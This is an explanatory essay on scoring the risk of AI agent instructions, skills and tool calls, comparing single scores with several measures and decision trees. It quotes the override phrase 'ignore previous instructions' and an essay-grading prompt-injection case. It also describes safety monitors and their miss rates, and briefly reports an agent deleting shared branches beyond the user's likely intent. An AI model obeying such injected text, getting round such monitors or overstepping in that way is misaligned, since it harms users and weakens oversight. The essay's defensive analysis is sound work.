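# Can a single risk score say how dangerous an instruction to an AI agent is?

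## What is scored, and what the number can mean

A risk score is one number, or one level on an ordered scale such as low to critical, meant to show how dangerous something is. Software firms have long scored email for spam and software flaws for severity. The best-known scale for flaws, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), runs from 0 to 10. Firms now also score the instructions AI agents receive and the actions they propose. A program compares the score with a cut-off, then allows the item, blocks it or sends it to a person for review.

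An AI agent is a large language model with tools, memory, planning and retrieval added so that it can act on its surroundings as well as write (Pan, Tian and colleagues, 2026, *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety*). Each action the agent proposes is a tool call, such as running a command, deleting a file, sending a message or querying a database. Tool calls make mistakes more serious because, as *AgentTrust* (Yang, 2026) points out, regenerating the model's output cannot undo a wrong deletion or a leaked password.

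Agents can also load skills, which are installable packages of instructions, often with code, for doing a task. *SkillVetBench* (Hossain, Puppala and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical "inbox-cleaner" skill whose instructions tell the agent to search the user's mailbox and delete matching messages. A skill usually works with whatever access the agent already has. The Cloud Security Alliance warns that if an agent holds a key to a company's code repository, every skill its user installs has that key too.

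Prompt injection means planting instructions in content that an agent will read, such as a web page or a file, to divert it from the user's task. Gen Agent Trust Hub's scanner report *ai-scoring* (2026) rates the risk of an essay-grading skill as medium. The skill pastes each essay straight into the model's prompt, so a student could write into the essay an order to ignore previous instructions and award a 5.

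### The objects that carry scores

The simplest thing to score is the text of a prompt. Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2* documents a small classifier that gives a string a "jailbreak score" (a jailbreak is a prompt written to get a model past its safety training). "Hello, world!" scores 0.001, while a prompt that first tells the model to ignore its previous instructions and then asks for something unsafe scores 1.000. OpenAI runs a comparable service that scores prompts and responses by category of harm, and suggests that developers use the results to filter content, send it for review or act against accounts.

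Scanners score skills before anyone installs them. Vercel's *Automated security audits now available for skills.sh* announced that three firms, Gen, Socket and Snyk, would audit the more than 60,000 skills in the skills.sh directory, and that users would see the risk levels before installing. Snyk's *skill-audit* (2026) gives a tool for vetting other skills an overall risk level of critical. It lists a critical finding, a suspicious download address, and a medium one, exposure to third-party content. Both carry the same note, "high risk: 0.90". In Snyk's *skill-hub* (2026), two medium findings also carry 0.90, and the overall level is medium. Readers have to guess what 0.90 measures. It is most likely the scanner's confidence that the finding is correct. It can't be severity, because critical and medium findings have the same number.

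Ten days after Snyk's audit, another directory scored what appears to be the same vetting tool at 0 out of 100, on a scale where higher is safer. The 15 issues in agentskill.sh's *skill-audit* (2026) include a line of credential-stealing code that the skill lists as an example of what to look out for.

Other software examines tool calls just before they run. *Prismor* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes an open-source program that does this for the coding agents Claude Code, Codex and Cursor. Claude Code also has its own checker, called auto mode. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, it became the default for new sessions on several paid plans on 14 August 2026. Its classifier gives a yes-or-no result for each action that reaches it, so the user never sees a number.

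Finally, some products score a whole agent system. Palo Alto Networks' *Risk Severity Calculations* describes how the security company labels each agent a customer runs, and then each platform of agents. OWASP, a software security non-profit, also has a scoring system for agentic AI, which is meant to help people decide whether to keep using a system, limit its features or drop it. Version 0.8 came out on 19 March 2026 (Huang, 2026, *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*).

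A risk score means different things depending on whether it rates a prompt, a skill or a tool call. The sentence in the inbox-cleaner contains no attack, so a prompt classifier is unlikely to flag it. As a skill, the same sentence can destroy a mailbox. As a tool call, it might delete three newsletters or ten years of correspondence, depending on the search terms the agent fills in.

### How software arrives at a number

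A classifier is a model trained on examples that people have labelled, here as attacks or harmless text. Given a new text, it returns a number between 0 and 1 for the label "malicious". The number reflects how strongly the text resembles the attacks in the training data, and does not measure what the agent could do if it obeyed.

A weighted formula starts from separate ratings and combines them. Hossain and colleagues rate a skill from 0 to 3 on five factors:

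- how easily a user's text can redirect the skill (weight 2)
- how sensitive the data it touches is (1.5)
- how hard its actions are to undo (1.5)
- how far harm could spread (2)
- how much more dangerous it becomes in combination with other skills (2)

Hossain and colleagues multiply each rating by its weight, add the results and divide by 2.7 to get a score from 0 to 10. The inbox-cleaner's ratings are 3, 2, 3, 1 and 2, so its score is (6 + 3 + 4.5 + 2 + 4) / 2.7, or about 7.2, which falls in their "high" band. They acknowledge that the weights are a design choice, not an estimate from data.

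Palo Alto Networks uses simpler arithmetic, adding 100 points for each critical risk found on an agent, 50 for each high one, 25 for each medium one and 10 for each low one. A total from 75 to 149 is labelled "high", so one critical risk (100) gets the same label as three medium ones (75). The company scores a platform by averaging its agents' scores, giving more weight to the riskier agents. In one of its examples, a platform has two critical agents, with an average score of 180, and 300 low-risk agents. The platform scores about 142, which is "high", although the two critical agents alone would have made it "critical".

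The remaining method is to ask a language model to pick the number. Pan and colleagues give a model the tool's name, its arguments and some extracted features, and ask for a level, a score and a reason. Their prompt labels scores up to 0.3 "low", up to 0.6 "medium", up to 0.85 "high", and anything above that "critical", which it describes as dangerous operations with severe impact. The prompt does not tie a score such as 0.6 to a frequency or a sum of money.

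In practice, developers mix these methods. Pan and colleagues combine the model's answer with a rule-based formula. *SkillVetBench* calculates its score exactly, but from five ratings that a language model judges. The score depends heavily on which model is used. On one set of labelled skills, the mean was 5.06 with Qwen2.5-32B as judge and 1.74 with Mixtral-8x7B.

### Severity, probability, expected loss, confidence

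Even if we know how a risk score was produced, we may not know what it measures. It could be severity, meaning how bad the harm would be if it happened, or the probability that harm happens. It could be expected loss, which is the sum of each possible harm's probability times its severity. It could also be the classifier's confidence that it put the text in the right category.

In one of the incidents behind Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", meaning old lines of work in a code repository. The agent listed the branches on the shared server and issued a command to delete them, though the user may have meant only the copies on one machine. In an invented example, such a request has a 5% chance of destroying work a colleague still needs, at a cost of $20,000, and a separate 20% chance of causing a mistake that costs $100 to fix.

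- Severity is high, because the worst outcome costs $20,000 and may be permanent.
- The probability of some harm is 25%, if the two mishaps never coincide.
- Expected loss is 0.05 × $20,000 + 0.20 × $100 = $1,020.
- A prompt-attack classifier's confidence in the label "malicious" should be near zero, since an honest user made an honest request.

An instruction that could do almost no harm can also get a high score. Suppose someone tells a chatbot with no tools to ignore its previous instructions and answer in rhyme. A good classifier could score this request close to 1, even though its severity and expected loss are almost zero.

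Published scores blur these meanings. Google Cloud's *Safety and content filters* describes two numbers for each category of harm, and in its sample output a response scores 0.95 for probability and 0.43 for severity under "dangerous content". But "probability" there means the likelihood that the response belongs in the category, not the likelihood that someone will be harmed. Google's *Safety settings*, the guide for another of the company's interfaces, illustrates the difference between probability and severity with two sentences: "The robot punched me" may be more likely to count as unsafe, while "The robot slashed me up" describes something worse. That interface blocks content based on probability alone, while the Cloud interface uses both numbers by default.

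The scale itself can also merge different risks. The rubric in *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge* (2025) runs from 3 for no risk down to 0 for likely severe risk, and gives a 1 both to a likely mild harm and to a possible severe one. Treating that shared score as a rough expected loss works only if the severe harm is worse by about the same factor as it is less likely, and the rubric specifies neither factor. Even an exact expected loss can give very different risks the same number. A one-in-10,000 chance of losing $1 million has an expected loss of $100, the same as a certain loss of $100. Pan and colleagues object to averages for this reason, because an average can stay small even when the rare outcome is ruinous.

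A software library from Mozilla.ai adds to the confusion by reporting the results of many different scanners in one "score" field. For Meta's classifier, *Prompt Guard 2* defines that field as the probability of the label "malicious" and calls it "canonical risk". For OpenAI's service, *OpenAI moderation* defines it as the highest score in any category of harm. A developer who sets the same cut-off for both is therefore comparing two different quantities.

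Yang's AgentTrust returns four separate outputs: a verdict (allow, warn, block or review), a risk level, a confidence and an explanation. On 300 test scenarios, it gave the expected verdict 95.0% of the time but the expected risk level only 73.7%, so it often got the verdict right and the risk level wrong.

### Thresholds and errors

A threshold is the score above which the software blocks an item or sends it for review. It need not be the midpoint of the scale. A developer who posted *Understanding category_scores moderation values* on OpenAI's forum had an image flagged for violence at a score of 0.35. A system can also use more than one threshold. *Uncertainty-Aware, Risk-Adaptive Access Control for Agentic Systems using an LLM-Judged TBAC Model* (2025) describes a design that calls in a human security officer if either the risk score or the model's uncertainty about its own judgement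 is too high.

Any threshold will flag some harmless prompts and miss some attacks. Groq's *Llama Prompt Guard 2 22M*, a page on the smaller version of Meta's classifier, reports that the classifier catches 88.7% of attacks at a setting that flags 1% of harmless prompts. If it screened 10,000 prompts at that setting, 100 of them attacks, it would miss about 11 attacks and flag about 99 harmless prompts.

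| | Flagged | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 89 | 11 | 100 |
| Harmless prompts | 99 | 9,801 | 9,900 |
| Total | 188 | 9,812 | 10,000 |

The false positive rate is the share of harmless items that the software flags, here 99 of 9,900, or 1%. The false negative rate is the share of dangerous items that it lets through, 11 of 100, or 11%. Precision is the share of flagged items that are dangerous, 89 of 188, or 47%. The base rate is the share of all items that are dangerous, 100 of 10,000, or 1%.

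Precision depends heavily on the base rate. If only 10 of the 10,000 prompts were attacks, the same classifier at the same threshold would catch about 9 of them and raise about 100 false alarms, so its precision would drop to roughly 8%.

Lowering the rate of either false alarms or missed dangers usually raises the other. Claude Code's auto mode has a quick first stage that leans towards blocking, and a slower second stage that re-examines whatever the first one flagged. On its own, the first stage blocked 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of a small set of real dangerous ones. With the second stage added, Anthropic found that the system blocked 0.4% of the harmless actions and missed 17% of the dangerous ones.

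### Ranking and calibration

A score ranks well if dangerous items tend to score higher than harmless ones. The usual measure is the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless item. Groq's page gives an AUC of 99.5% for English jailbreaks, which is close to a perfect ranking.

A score is calibrated if its stated probabilities match what happens, so that about 20% of the items scored 0.2 turn out positive. Calibration is separate from how well a score ranks items. Halving every score a classifier produces keeps the items in the same order, so the AUC doesn't change, but an item that scored 0.8 now scores 0.4. If the classifier had given each of the 188 flagged prompts in the table a score of 0.95, it would have been badly overconfident on that traffic, because fewer than half of them were attacks.

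Whether a score needs to be a probability or only needs to rank items correctly depends on its use. A reviewer with time for 50 items a day needs only the ranking. A company that wants to block anything with an expected loss above $500 has to multiply a probability by a cost, and a score that only ranks items will give it the wrong answer. Providers have sometimes warned against using scores as probabilities. In earlier documentation, quoted in the forum post *Category Scores from Moderation OpenAI API*, OpenAI told developers that its scores "should not be interpreted as probabilities". Measurements are needed to determine how far this use is justified for guard models, which are language models trained to label text safe or unsafe.

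### Two views

Supporters of a single risk score hold that one well-made number is enough to rank instructions and decide how to handle them. They treat severity, likelihood and context as inputs to that number.

Supporters of the several-measures view argue that judging danger requires several quantities, or fixed rules, because a single number leaves out information needed to decide how to respond. They argue that a likely nuisance and an unlikely disaster can get the same score even though they call for different responses.

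They differ on five questions: whether scorers agree with one another and predict harm, whether anyone can read the scores as probabilities, how much the danger depends on context, what happens when authors try to lower their instructions' scores, and how reviewers respond to warnings.

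## The case for a single score

Supporters of a single score start from the fact that an agent's action either goes ahead or doesn't. Whoever decides may want to consider how bad the harm could be, how likely it is, whether anyone could undo it and how much the user needs the work, but they must reach one answer. On this view, a company that blocks one action and allows another has weighed these considerations against each other, even if nobody wrote down the weights.

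They argue that it is better to write them down. Suppose a company blocks every command that deletes files and allows every outgoing email. One deletion has a 1% chance of causing a $1,000 loss, one email has a 1% chance of leaking data worth $50,000, and a needless block of either costs $5 in lost time. The expected loss is $10 for the deletion and $500 for the email. The company would lose $490 less on average, with the same number of blocks, if it blocked the email and allowed the deletion. Comparing the two actions on one scale makes this obvious, but a company with separate policies for files and email could easily miss it.

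### The threshold rule

A common scale also shows where to put the threshold. Elkan's (2001) *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* gives the general rule for classifiers whose mistakes have unequal costs, which is to choose the option with the lowest expected cost. Let p be the probability that an action causes harm, L the loss if it does, and c the cost of blocking a harmless action. In the simplest case, correct decisions cost nothing.

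- Allowing the action has an expected cost of p × L.
- Blocking it costs c only if the action was harmless, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × c.

Blocking is therefore cheaper when p × L > (1 − p) × c. Moving the terms with p to one side gives p × (c + L) > c, so the company should block when

p > c / (c + L).

If a missed danger is as bad as a needless block, the threshold for blocking is a 0.5 probability of harm. If a missed danger is 999 times as bad, the threshold falls to 0.001, and the company should block even an action that is 99.8% likely to be harmless. Elkan makes the same point about card payments, where a bank can be right to refuse a large transaction that is probably legitimate.

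The threshold depends only on the ratio of c to L, so doubling both leaves it unchanged. Elkan shows that even when correct decisions have costs too, the four possible costs reduce to one threshold, so the decision has "only one degree of freedom". The strongest argument for a single score is that when the costs are the same for every action, p is all anyone needs to know about an action to decide whether to block it.

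The formula also works backwards. A threshold of t makes sense only if L/c equals (1 − t)/t. Elkan notes that standard learning algorithms implicitly use 0.5, which treats a missed danger as no worse than a needless block. A developer who blocks only above 0.9 is treating a needless block as nine times worse than a missed danger, which would be a strange choice for an agent that can delete a company's database. (All this assumes that the score is a probability.)

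### When costs differ from action to action

In practice L is rarely the same for every action, and the threshold for refusing changes with it, as in Elkan's card example. Refusing a fraudulent payment is worth $20 to the bank because it may prevent further fraud, while refusing a legitimate one costs $20 because it annoys the customer. Approving a fraudulent payment loses the whole amount, and approving a legitimate one earns 2% of it. The bank should therefore refuse a $100 payment once the probability of fraud passes about 15%, but a $10,000 payment once it passes about 2%.

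So a bank that used one probability threshold for all payments would get many of them wrong. It can still decide with one number if it calculates, for each payment, how much better off it would be on average by refusing. The best version of the single-score view therefore uses expected loss, not probability or severity alone. This requires someone to estimate the loss L for every action as well as the probability p. In *How to deal with the case when one class is rare?* (2001), Elkan acknowledged that in many fields both the costs and the probabilities are unknown and have to be estimated from data.

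Supporters can also answer the complaint that a number ignores context, since context can go into the estimates of p and L. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) lists what a score calculated before a tool call should take into account:

- what the action does, such as reading, deleting or transferring
- what it touches, such as a production server or a financial account
- whether untrusted text has influenced the agent
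- who passed authority to the agent, and whether that authority has expired
- whether the agent is behaving unusually, for example by sending far more data than normal

Cursor's *auto review*, which describes the classifier that checks its coding agent's actions, gives the example of the command "python script.py", which may be safe or unsafe depending on what the file contains. The classifier can open the file before deciding. Cursor also made needless blocks less disruptive by sending an explanation back to the agent instead of interrupting the user with an approval prompt. Less disruptive blocks justify a lower threshold. If c fell from 1 to 0.1 while L stayed at 999, the threshold would fall from 0.001 to about 0.0001.

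Adding human review as a third option doesn't require a second score. Suppose that c is 1 and L is 999 as before, that each review counts as a loss of 0.1, and that the reviewer is always right. The policy with the lowest expected loss is to allow actions with a probability of harm below about 0.0001, block those above 0.9 and send the rest to the reviewer. Reviewers who make mistakes prevent less loss, so the range sent to them should be narrower.

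### Very small probabilities

A threshold of 0.001 requires a very precise score. The score has to separate actions with a 0.0005 chance of harm, which should go ahead, from actions with a 0.002 chance, which should not. Both appear as 0.00 on a display with two decimal places.

Checking such a score takes a lot of data. If 10,000 actions each have a 0.001 chance of causing harm, the expected number of harmful actions is 10, but chance could easily make it 5 or 15. With only 1,000 actions, the expected number is one, which is too few to tell a true rate of 0.001 from 0.002.

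Small errors at this end of the scale can also greatly increase the total cost. Suppose a classifier gives a score of 0.0005 to a kind of action whose true probability of harm is 0.005, an error of less than half a percentage point. The company allows 10,000 of these actions and suffers 50 harms, at a total cost of 49,950. That is about five times the 9,950 it would have cost to block them all.

Scores also need correcting when attacks are more or less common in real traffic than in the training data, and Elkan gives a formula for this. Suppose a classifier's training data was half attacks and half harmless text, and its scores are correct probabilities for that mixture. If one item in 1,000 in real traffic is an attack, a score of 0.95 corresponds to a probability of only about 0.019, and a score of 0.5 corresponds to 0.001, the threshold in the example above. The correction works only if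 both the attacks and the harmless items in real traffic resemble those in the training data.

Naive Bayes classifiers, which treat each feature of an item as separate evidence, tend to give probabilities too close to 0 or 1, but they usually rank items correctly. For scores like these, Elkan recommends using real examples to find the score at which the true probability crosses the threshold, and setting the cutoff there. If the costs are the same for every action, a company could therefore manage with a good ranking and one cutoff. But for a threshold of 0.001, it would need many thousands of labelled actions to find that cutoff. If L varies between actions, the company needs a different threshold for each value of L, which again requires a calibrated score.

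### Limited review time

Even a company that never blocks actions automatically has to decide which ones its reviewers check first. If they can check 50 of the day's 2,000 flagged actions, and every check takes equally long and prevents the harm, the best choice is the 50 with the highest expected loss.

An action with a 20% chance of causing a $100 mistake has an expected loss of $20, while one with a 0.5% chance of causing a $50,000 mistake has an expected loss of $250. The second should therefore rank higher, although a ranking by probability would put it lower. If probability and severity are shown in separate columns, each reviewer still has to work out an order, and two reviewers may well disagree.

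*A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution* (2026) proposes a score for this kind of use. Its formula multiplies the likelihood of each type of threat by a weighted impact and an adjustment factor, then adds the results. The total ranks the actions open to an agent and sets the thresholds for review. Separate rules forbid any action that breaks a security policy, whatever its score. This precaution is sensible, but it is also a significant concession, because if the risk estimates were good enough, a low expected loss would be reason enough to allow the action.

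### AIVSS, a single score for agent systems

Security teams already use scores to decide which software flaws to fix first. Some use CVSS, which rates severity, and some use EPSS, a daily estimate of the probability that someone will exploit a flaw within 30 days. Version 0.8 of OWASP's Agentic AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) extends CVSS to agents. OWASP reasons that the same flaw does more damage in a more capable system, and gives the example of a database flaw that CVSS rates 8.0. The flaw is dangerous in a passive reporting tool but catastrophic in an agent that can read the database and email its contents to a competitor.

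An assessor starts with the flaw's score under CVSS version 4.0, which rates harm to other connected systems separately from harm to the system with the flaw. The assessor then rates the agent on ten factors, each as 0 (absent), 0.5 (limited) or 1 (full). The table shows the ratings for one of OWASP's worked examples, in which an attacker uses prompt injection to gradually shift the goal of a long-running online assistant until it gives inaccurate results.

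| Factor | What the assessor rates | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Acting without human approval | 0.5 |
| Tools | Range and power of external tools | 0 |
| Language | Control through ordinary language | 1 |
| Context | Decisions based on its surroundings | 1 |
| Non-determinism | Different actions from the same input | 1 |
| Opacity | Difficulty of tracing why it acted | 1 |
| Persistence | Memory kept between sessions | 1 |
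| Identity | Taking on other roles or permissions | 0 |
| Multi-agent | Working with other agents | 0 |
| Self-modification | Changing its own goals, tools or code | 1 |
| Total | | 6.5 |

The calculation then has two steps.

- Uplift = (10 − CVSS score) × (factor total / 10) × threat multiplier
- AIVSS = (CVSS score + uplift) × mitigation factor

The threat multiplier is 1.00 if attackers are already exploiting the flaw, 0.97 if working exploit code or a detailed walkthrough exists, and 0.50 if nobody has reported an exploit. The mitigation factor is 1.00 for weak or absent defences, 0.83 for partial ones and 0.67 for strong ones. OWASP describes the 0.67 as a provisional value that its designers agreed on and expect to revise when they have data.

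CVSS gives the assistant's flaw a score of 2.1, or "low". The uplift is (10 − 2.1) × 0.65 × 0.97, or about 4.98. With weak defences, the AIVSS score is 2.1 + 4.98, which rounds to 7.1, or "high". Strong defences would reduce it to 4.7, or "medium". Most of the score comes from the agent's design, so OWASP advises focusing on restricting the agent, for instance by shortening its memory, more than on the flaw itself.

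The result scores a weakness in an agent system, and readers can't use it to compare how dangerous two instructions are. The ten ratings describe the agent, so they are the same whether a user asks it to fix a typo or wipe a server.

AIVSS scores can't go into the threshold rule either, because they are neither probabilities nor amounts of loss. OWASP warns that the step from 5 to 6 doesn't represent the same increase in harm as the step from 9 to 10. It tells assessors never to average scores and to treat scores in the same band as equivalent, so a 9.7 is no more urgent than a 9.4. This makes the scores less useful for ranking repairs. In OWASP's ten worked examples, the CVSS scores run from 2.1 to 9.4, but the AIVSS scores run only from 7.1 to 10.0. Seven of the ten are "critical", and a team with time to fix only three of those seven can't use the scores to choose which.

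OWASP's project team is also developing a decision tree to accompany the score. It uses Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC), a method that produces an action instead of a number. CERT/CC's *AIVSS*, an unfinished draft from the software security centre at Carnegie Mellon University, shows how such a tree could work. Its three inputs each have three levels: whether anyone is exploiting the flaw, how autonomous the agent is, and how much of the organisation a compromise could damage. Each of the 27 combinations leads to one of four actions: defer, scheduled, out-of-cycle or immediate. For example, if exploit code is public, the agent works independently within one field and a compromise would disrupt a major business function, the action is "out-of-cycle".

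Supporters of a single score could point out that those four answers are ordered, so the tree also produces a single ranking. But the tree keeps its inputs visible, and it doesn't multiply autonomy and exploitation together as if they were quantities.

### Scoring a million actions

Researchers can also use a score to describe a large number of actions without deciding what to do about any of them. For *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic randomly sampled 998,481 tool calls from its public API, the interface that customers use to build software on its Claude models. Claude rated each call's risk from 1 (no consequences if something went wrong) to 10 (possible substantial harm), and rated its autonomy on a separate ten-point scale. Anthropic then grouped similar calls into clusters and averaged the scores in each cluster.

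The great majority of actions were low-risk. Even the riskiest cluster Anthropic lists, planting disguised code to steal access keys, averaged only 6.0. Moving reactive chemicals in a laboratory averaged 4.8, retrieving patients' medical records 4.4, and trading cryptocurrency autonomously 2.2. About 80% of calls came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, and 73% appeared to have a human involved in some way. Only 0.8% of the actions appeared irreversible, though that is still about 8,000 calls.

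This is a good use for a rough score. If Claude rates some calls slightly too high and others slightly too low, the errors partly cancel out in an average over thousands of calls. They don't cancel if Claude consistently misjudges a type of action. Anthropic's privacy rules kept it from checking for this by reading the calls, but it validated the ratings against internal data where it could. It also found that Claude sometimes reported human involvement where there was none, so the 73% is an upper limit.

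Anthropic lists other limits. The sample covers only its own customers, and agents that make more calls count for more. Claude rated each call without seeing the whole sequence of actions it belonged to, and it could not tell real use from tests. Anthropic believes that many of the attempts to steal data, including some of the riskiest clusters, were security evaluations. The company left out clusters with too few calls or customers, so rare uses don't appear.

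The scale has no fixed criteria for each level. Anthropic relied on Claude's general judgement and treats the scores as a way to compare actions, with little meaning in absolute terms. A company could reasonably use them to see whether its agents are doing riskier work than last year, but not to decide whether to block an action rated 4, because nothing connects a 4 to a probability of harm or a size of loss.

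Other researchers have rated tools instead of actions. *How are AI agents used?* (2026) classified 177,436 publicly available agent tools by task and by how much was at stake, to spot high-stakes uses early. Both studies separate the danger of a task from other facts about it. Anthropic could have combined risk and autonomy into one score, as AIVSS does, but that would have hidden that the cryptocurrency cluster scored 2.2 for risk and 7.7 for autonomy, while the laboratory cluster scored 4.8 and 2.9.

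## The case for several measures and fixed rules

The idea that risk needs several measures is much older than AI agents. In *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, Kaplan and Garrick (1981) argued that anyone analysing a risk has to ask what can go wrong, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be. They defined the risk as the whole table of answers, in which each row gives a scenario, its probability and its damage.

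They rejected the common definition of risk as probability times consequence because it treats an unlikely disaster and a likely nuisance as the same. When there are several scenarios, that definition gives the average damage. They thought a single number was "not a big enough concept to communicate the idea of risk", and preferred a curve showing, for each amount of damage, the probability of suffering at least that much.

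The earlier request to "clean up old branches" had an expected loss of $1,020. An action with a 51% chance of losing $2,000 has the same expected loss but a very different curve.

| Action | Chance of losing at least $100 | At least $2,000 | At least $20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean up old branches | 25% | 5% | 5% |
| 51% chance of losing $2,000 | 51% | 51% | 0% |

A manager who could absorb a loss of $2,000 but not one of $20,000 needs the last column, and can't calculate it from the expected loss.

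Kaplan and Garrick thought that even a single curve was too simple. Analysts are unsure of the probabilities, so they should draw a family of curves. Some kinds of harm, such as deaths and property damage, need separate axes. No list of scenarios is complete, so the table should have a row for "other" with its own probability. On this approach, a scanner that finds nothing wrong with a skill should still estimate the chance that the skill does harm in a way nobody thought to look for.

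They also held that risk depends on what the observer knows. Their example is a man in Los Angeles who had a rattlesnake in his mailbox. He would have said reaching in was perfectly safe, but anyone who knew about the snake would have disagreed.

### Equal averages, different problems

Suppose one action has a 10% chance of losing $100, and another has a 0.001% chance of losing $1,000,000. Each has an expected loss of $10.

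A company whose agents take the first action 1,000 times a day will lose about $10,000 a day. It will notice quickly, and it can budget for the losses or find a safer way to do the task. If its agents take the second action equally often, the company will probably see nothing wrong for weeks, but it has about a 1% chance each day of losing $1 million. Over a year, the chance of at least one such loss is about 97%.

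Human review also suits the first action better than the second. A perfect reviewer would prevent one harm for every 10 checks of the first action, but only one for every 100,000 checks of the second. Each check saves $10 on average either way, but few people could stay alert through 100,000 checks. A backup or a spending cap would be a more sensible precaution for the second action.

Supporters of a single score can reply that it should give extra weight to large losses, which expected loss does not. Economists do this with a utility function. One common choice treats every halving of a company's money as equally bad. We can use it to calculate the most a company should pay to avoid each action.

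| Company's money | To avoid a 10% chance of losing $100 | To avoid a 0.001% chance of losing $1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| $1.01 million | $10 | $47 |
| $2 million | $10 | $14 |
| $1 billion | $10 | $10 |

The reply works for only one decision-maker at a time. The smallest company should treat the second action as almost five times worse than the first, while the largest can treat them as equal. A firm that publishes a single score for a skill can't know which of these companies will install it. It would have to publish the probabilities and losses and let each customer calculate its own score, which is roughly what advocates of several measures propose.

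### How rankings go wrong

Many organisations use a risk matrix instead of calculating an expected loss. The matrix is a grid with bands of likelihood along one side and severity along the other, and each cell gives a level such as "low" or "medium". The blog Eight to Late (2009) explains a proof by the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox that a matrix can put risks in the wrong order. If the more severe risks tend to be less likely, ranking them at random can work better than using the matrix.

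For example, suppose a small grid divides probability at 50% and loss at $5,000. An action is "low" if both values are in the lower band, "high" if both are in the upper band, and "medium" otherwise.

| Probability | Loss | Level | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | $1,000 | Medium | $650 |
| 40% | $3,500 | Low | $1,400 |
| 10% | $6,500 | Medium | $650 |

In these examples, the probability falls by 10 percentage points for every extra $1,000 of loss. Among actions that follow this pattern, every "low" action has a higher expected loss than every "medium" one, so the grid ranks these pairs less accurately than random guessing would. The actions of AI agents may well follow a similar pattern, since developers have most reason to guard against the most destructive ones.

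This is a good argument against crude bands but a weak one against numbers, because the exact expected losses rank the three actions correctly.

Exact numbers can still mislead a team that works down a list. Cox (2009) points out in *What's Wrong with Hazard-Ranking Systems?* that the repairs at the top of a priority list may not be the best set to choose when their benefits are correlated. Suppose attackers will use one of two equally likely techniques next year. Repairs A and B would each save $10,000 only if attackers use the first technique, while repair C would save $9,000 only if they use the second.

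The expected savings are $5,000 for A, $5,000 for B and $4,500 for C. A team with time for two repairs would pick A and B from the list, and would have a 50% chance of saving nothing. If it repaired A and C instead, it would save at least $9,000, and its average saving would be only $500 lower. Many teams would prefer A and C, but they couldn't identify C as the better second choice from any score for C alone, because C's value depends on what else they repair.

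### More than two responses

One probability is enough when a developer can only allow or block an action, as with Claude Code's auto mode, and only one kind of harm is possible and its severity is known. The threshold rule then determines whether to allow or block the action. But developers often have other options, which protect against different things.

Suppose one action has a 2% chance of deleting files worth $1,000, and another has a 2% chance of causing a data leak that would cost the company $1,000. Backing up the files prevents any loss from a deletion, and masking the data prevents any loss from a leak. Each precaution costs $1, while blocking either action costs $5 in lost work. The table gives the expected cost of each response.

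| Response | Action that might delete files | Action that might leak data |
|---|---|---|
| Allow | $20 | $20 |
| Back up first | $1 | $21 |
| Mask the data | $21 | $1 |
| Block | $5 | $5 |

Both actions have an expected loss of $20, so the developer can't tell from a single score that one needs a backup and the other needs masking. With only the score, the safe choice would be to block both, at five times the cost.

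The expected cost of a response is the cost of carrying it out plus the expected loss it fails to prevent. To choose between responses, the developer needs a separate estimate of expected loss for each kind of harm. The total would be enough only if each response reduced every kind of harm by the same proportion, and backups, for example, do nothing about leaks.

The table still compares everything in dollars, as supporters of a single score could fairly point out. But the developer needs the separate estimates to fill it in, and a scanner that adds the harms together before publishing its score doesn't provide them.

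### CISA's decision tree

SSVC, the decision-tree method that OWASP's team is adapting for agents, avoids numbers altogether because, as Spring, Householder and colleagues (2021) write in *Prioritizing Vulnerability Response*, "Decisions are not numbers". CVSS scores are accurate only to within half a point, so by their calculation a flaw scored 8.9 has a 40% chance of belonging in the "critical" band, which starts at 9.0.

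They also argued that different organisations need different priorities, so an aviation company should not have to rank flaws the same way as a company that makes word processors. They thought that numbers are more useful when people have good data and agree on how to measure, and that neither was yet true of software flaws.

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency has its own version of the tree. The guide from CISA (2022) sorts flaws by four decision points:

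- **Exploitation:** whether attackers are already using the flaw ("active"), a way to exploit it is public ("public proof of concept"), or neither ("none").
- **Automatable:** whether an attacker could reliably automate every step from finding targets to exploiting them.
- **Technical impact:** whether the attacker would gain total or only partial control of the software.
- **Mission and well-being:** a low, medium or high rating that combines how essential the software is to organisations' work with how badly an attack could hurt people.

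Each combination leads to one of four outcomes:

- **Track:** take no action for now, and fix the flaw on the normal update schedule.
- **Track\*:** watch the flaw more closely, but keep to the normal schedule.
- **Attend:** involve supervisors, and fix the flaw sooner than normal.
- **Act:** involve senior leaders as well, and fix the flaw as soon as possible.

Suppose a server that agents use to look up records has a flaw that lets anyone on the internet run code on it without logging in. Instructions for doing so are public, but nobody has reported an attack. Exploitation is therefore "public proof of concept", the attack is automatable, and the technical impact is total. Two government agencies use the server to support essential work, but its failure would barely affect the public, so mission and well-being is medium. Together, these four ratings lead to the outcome Track\*.

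The next day, a credible source reports an attack. Only the first answer changes, but the outcome rises two levels to Act. An analyst who has to justify emergency work can cite the reported attack as the reason. Of the tree's 36 combinations of answers, only four lead to Act, and all four require evidence of real attacks.

A single score could sort flaws in almost the same way, however. Suppose a flaw gets 6 points for active exploitation or 1 for a public proof of concept, 3 if it is automatable, 2 for total technical impact, and 2 for a medium mission rating or 6 for a high one. CISA's tree labels a flaw Act exactly when it has 13 points or more, and Attend exactly when it has 9 to 12. These points don't separate Track from Track\*, but CISA recommends the same update schedule for both.

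The choice between a tree and a score matters less than the slogan suggests. The tree's advantage is that CISA decided directly what to do in each situation. The points work only because they reproduce those decisions. Most scoring formulas start with the weights, and users then have to work out what a 7 should mean. Other organisations can also make different decisions. CISA's web page on the method, *Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC)*, directs those with different missions to other trees.

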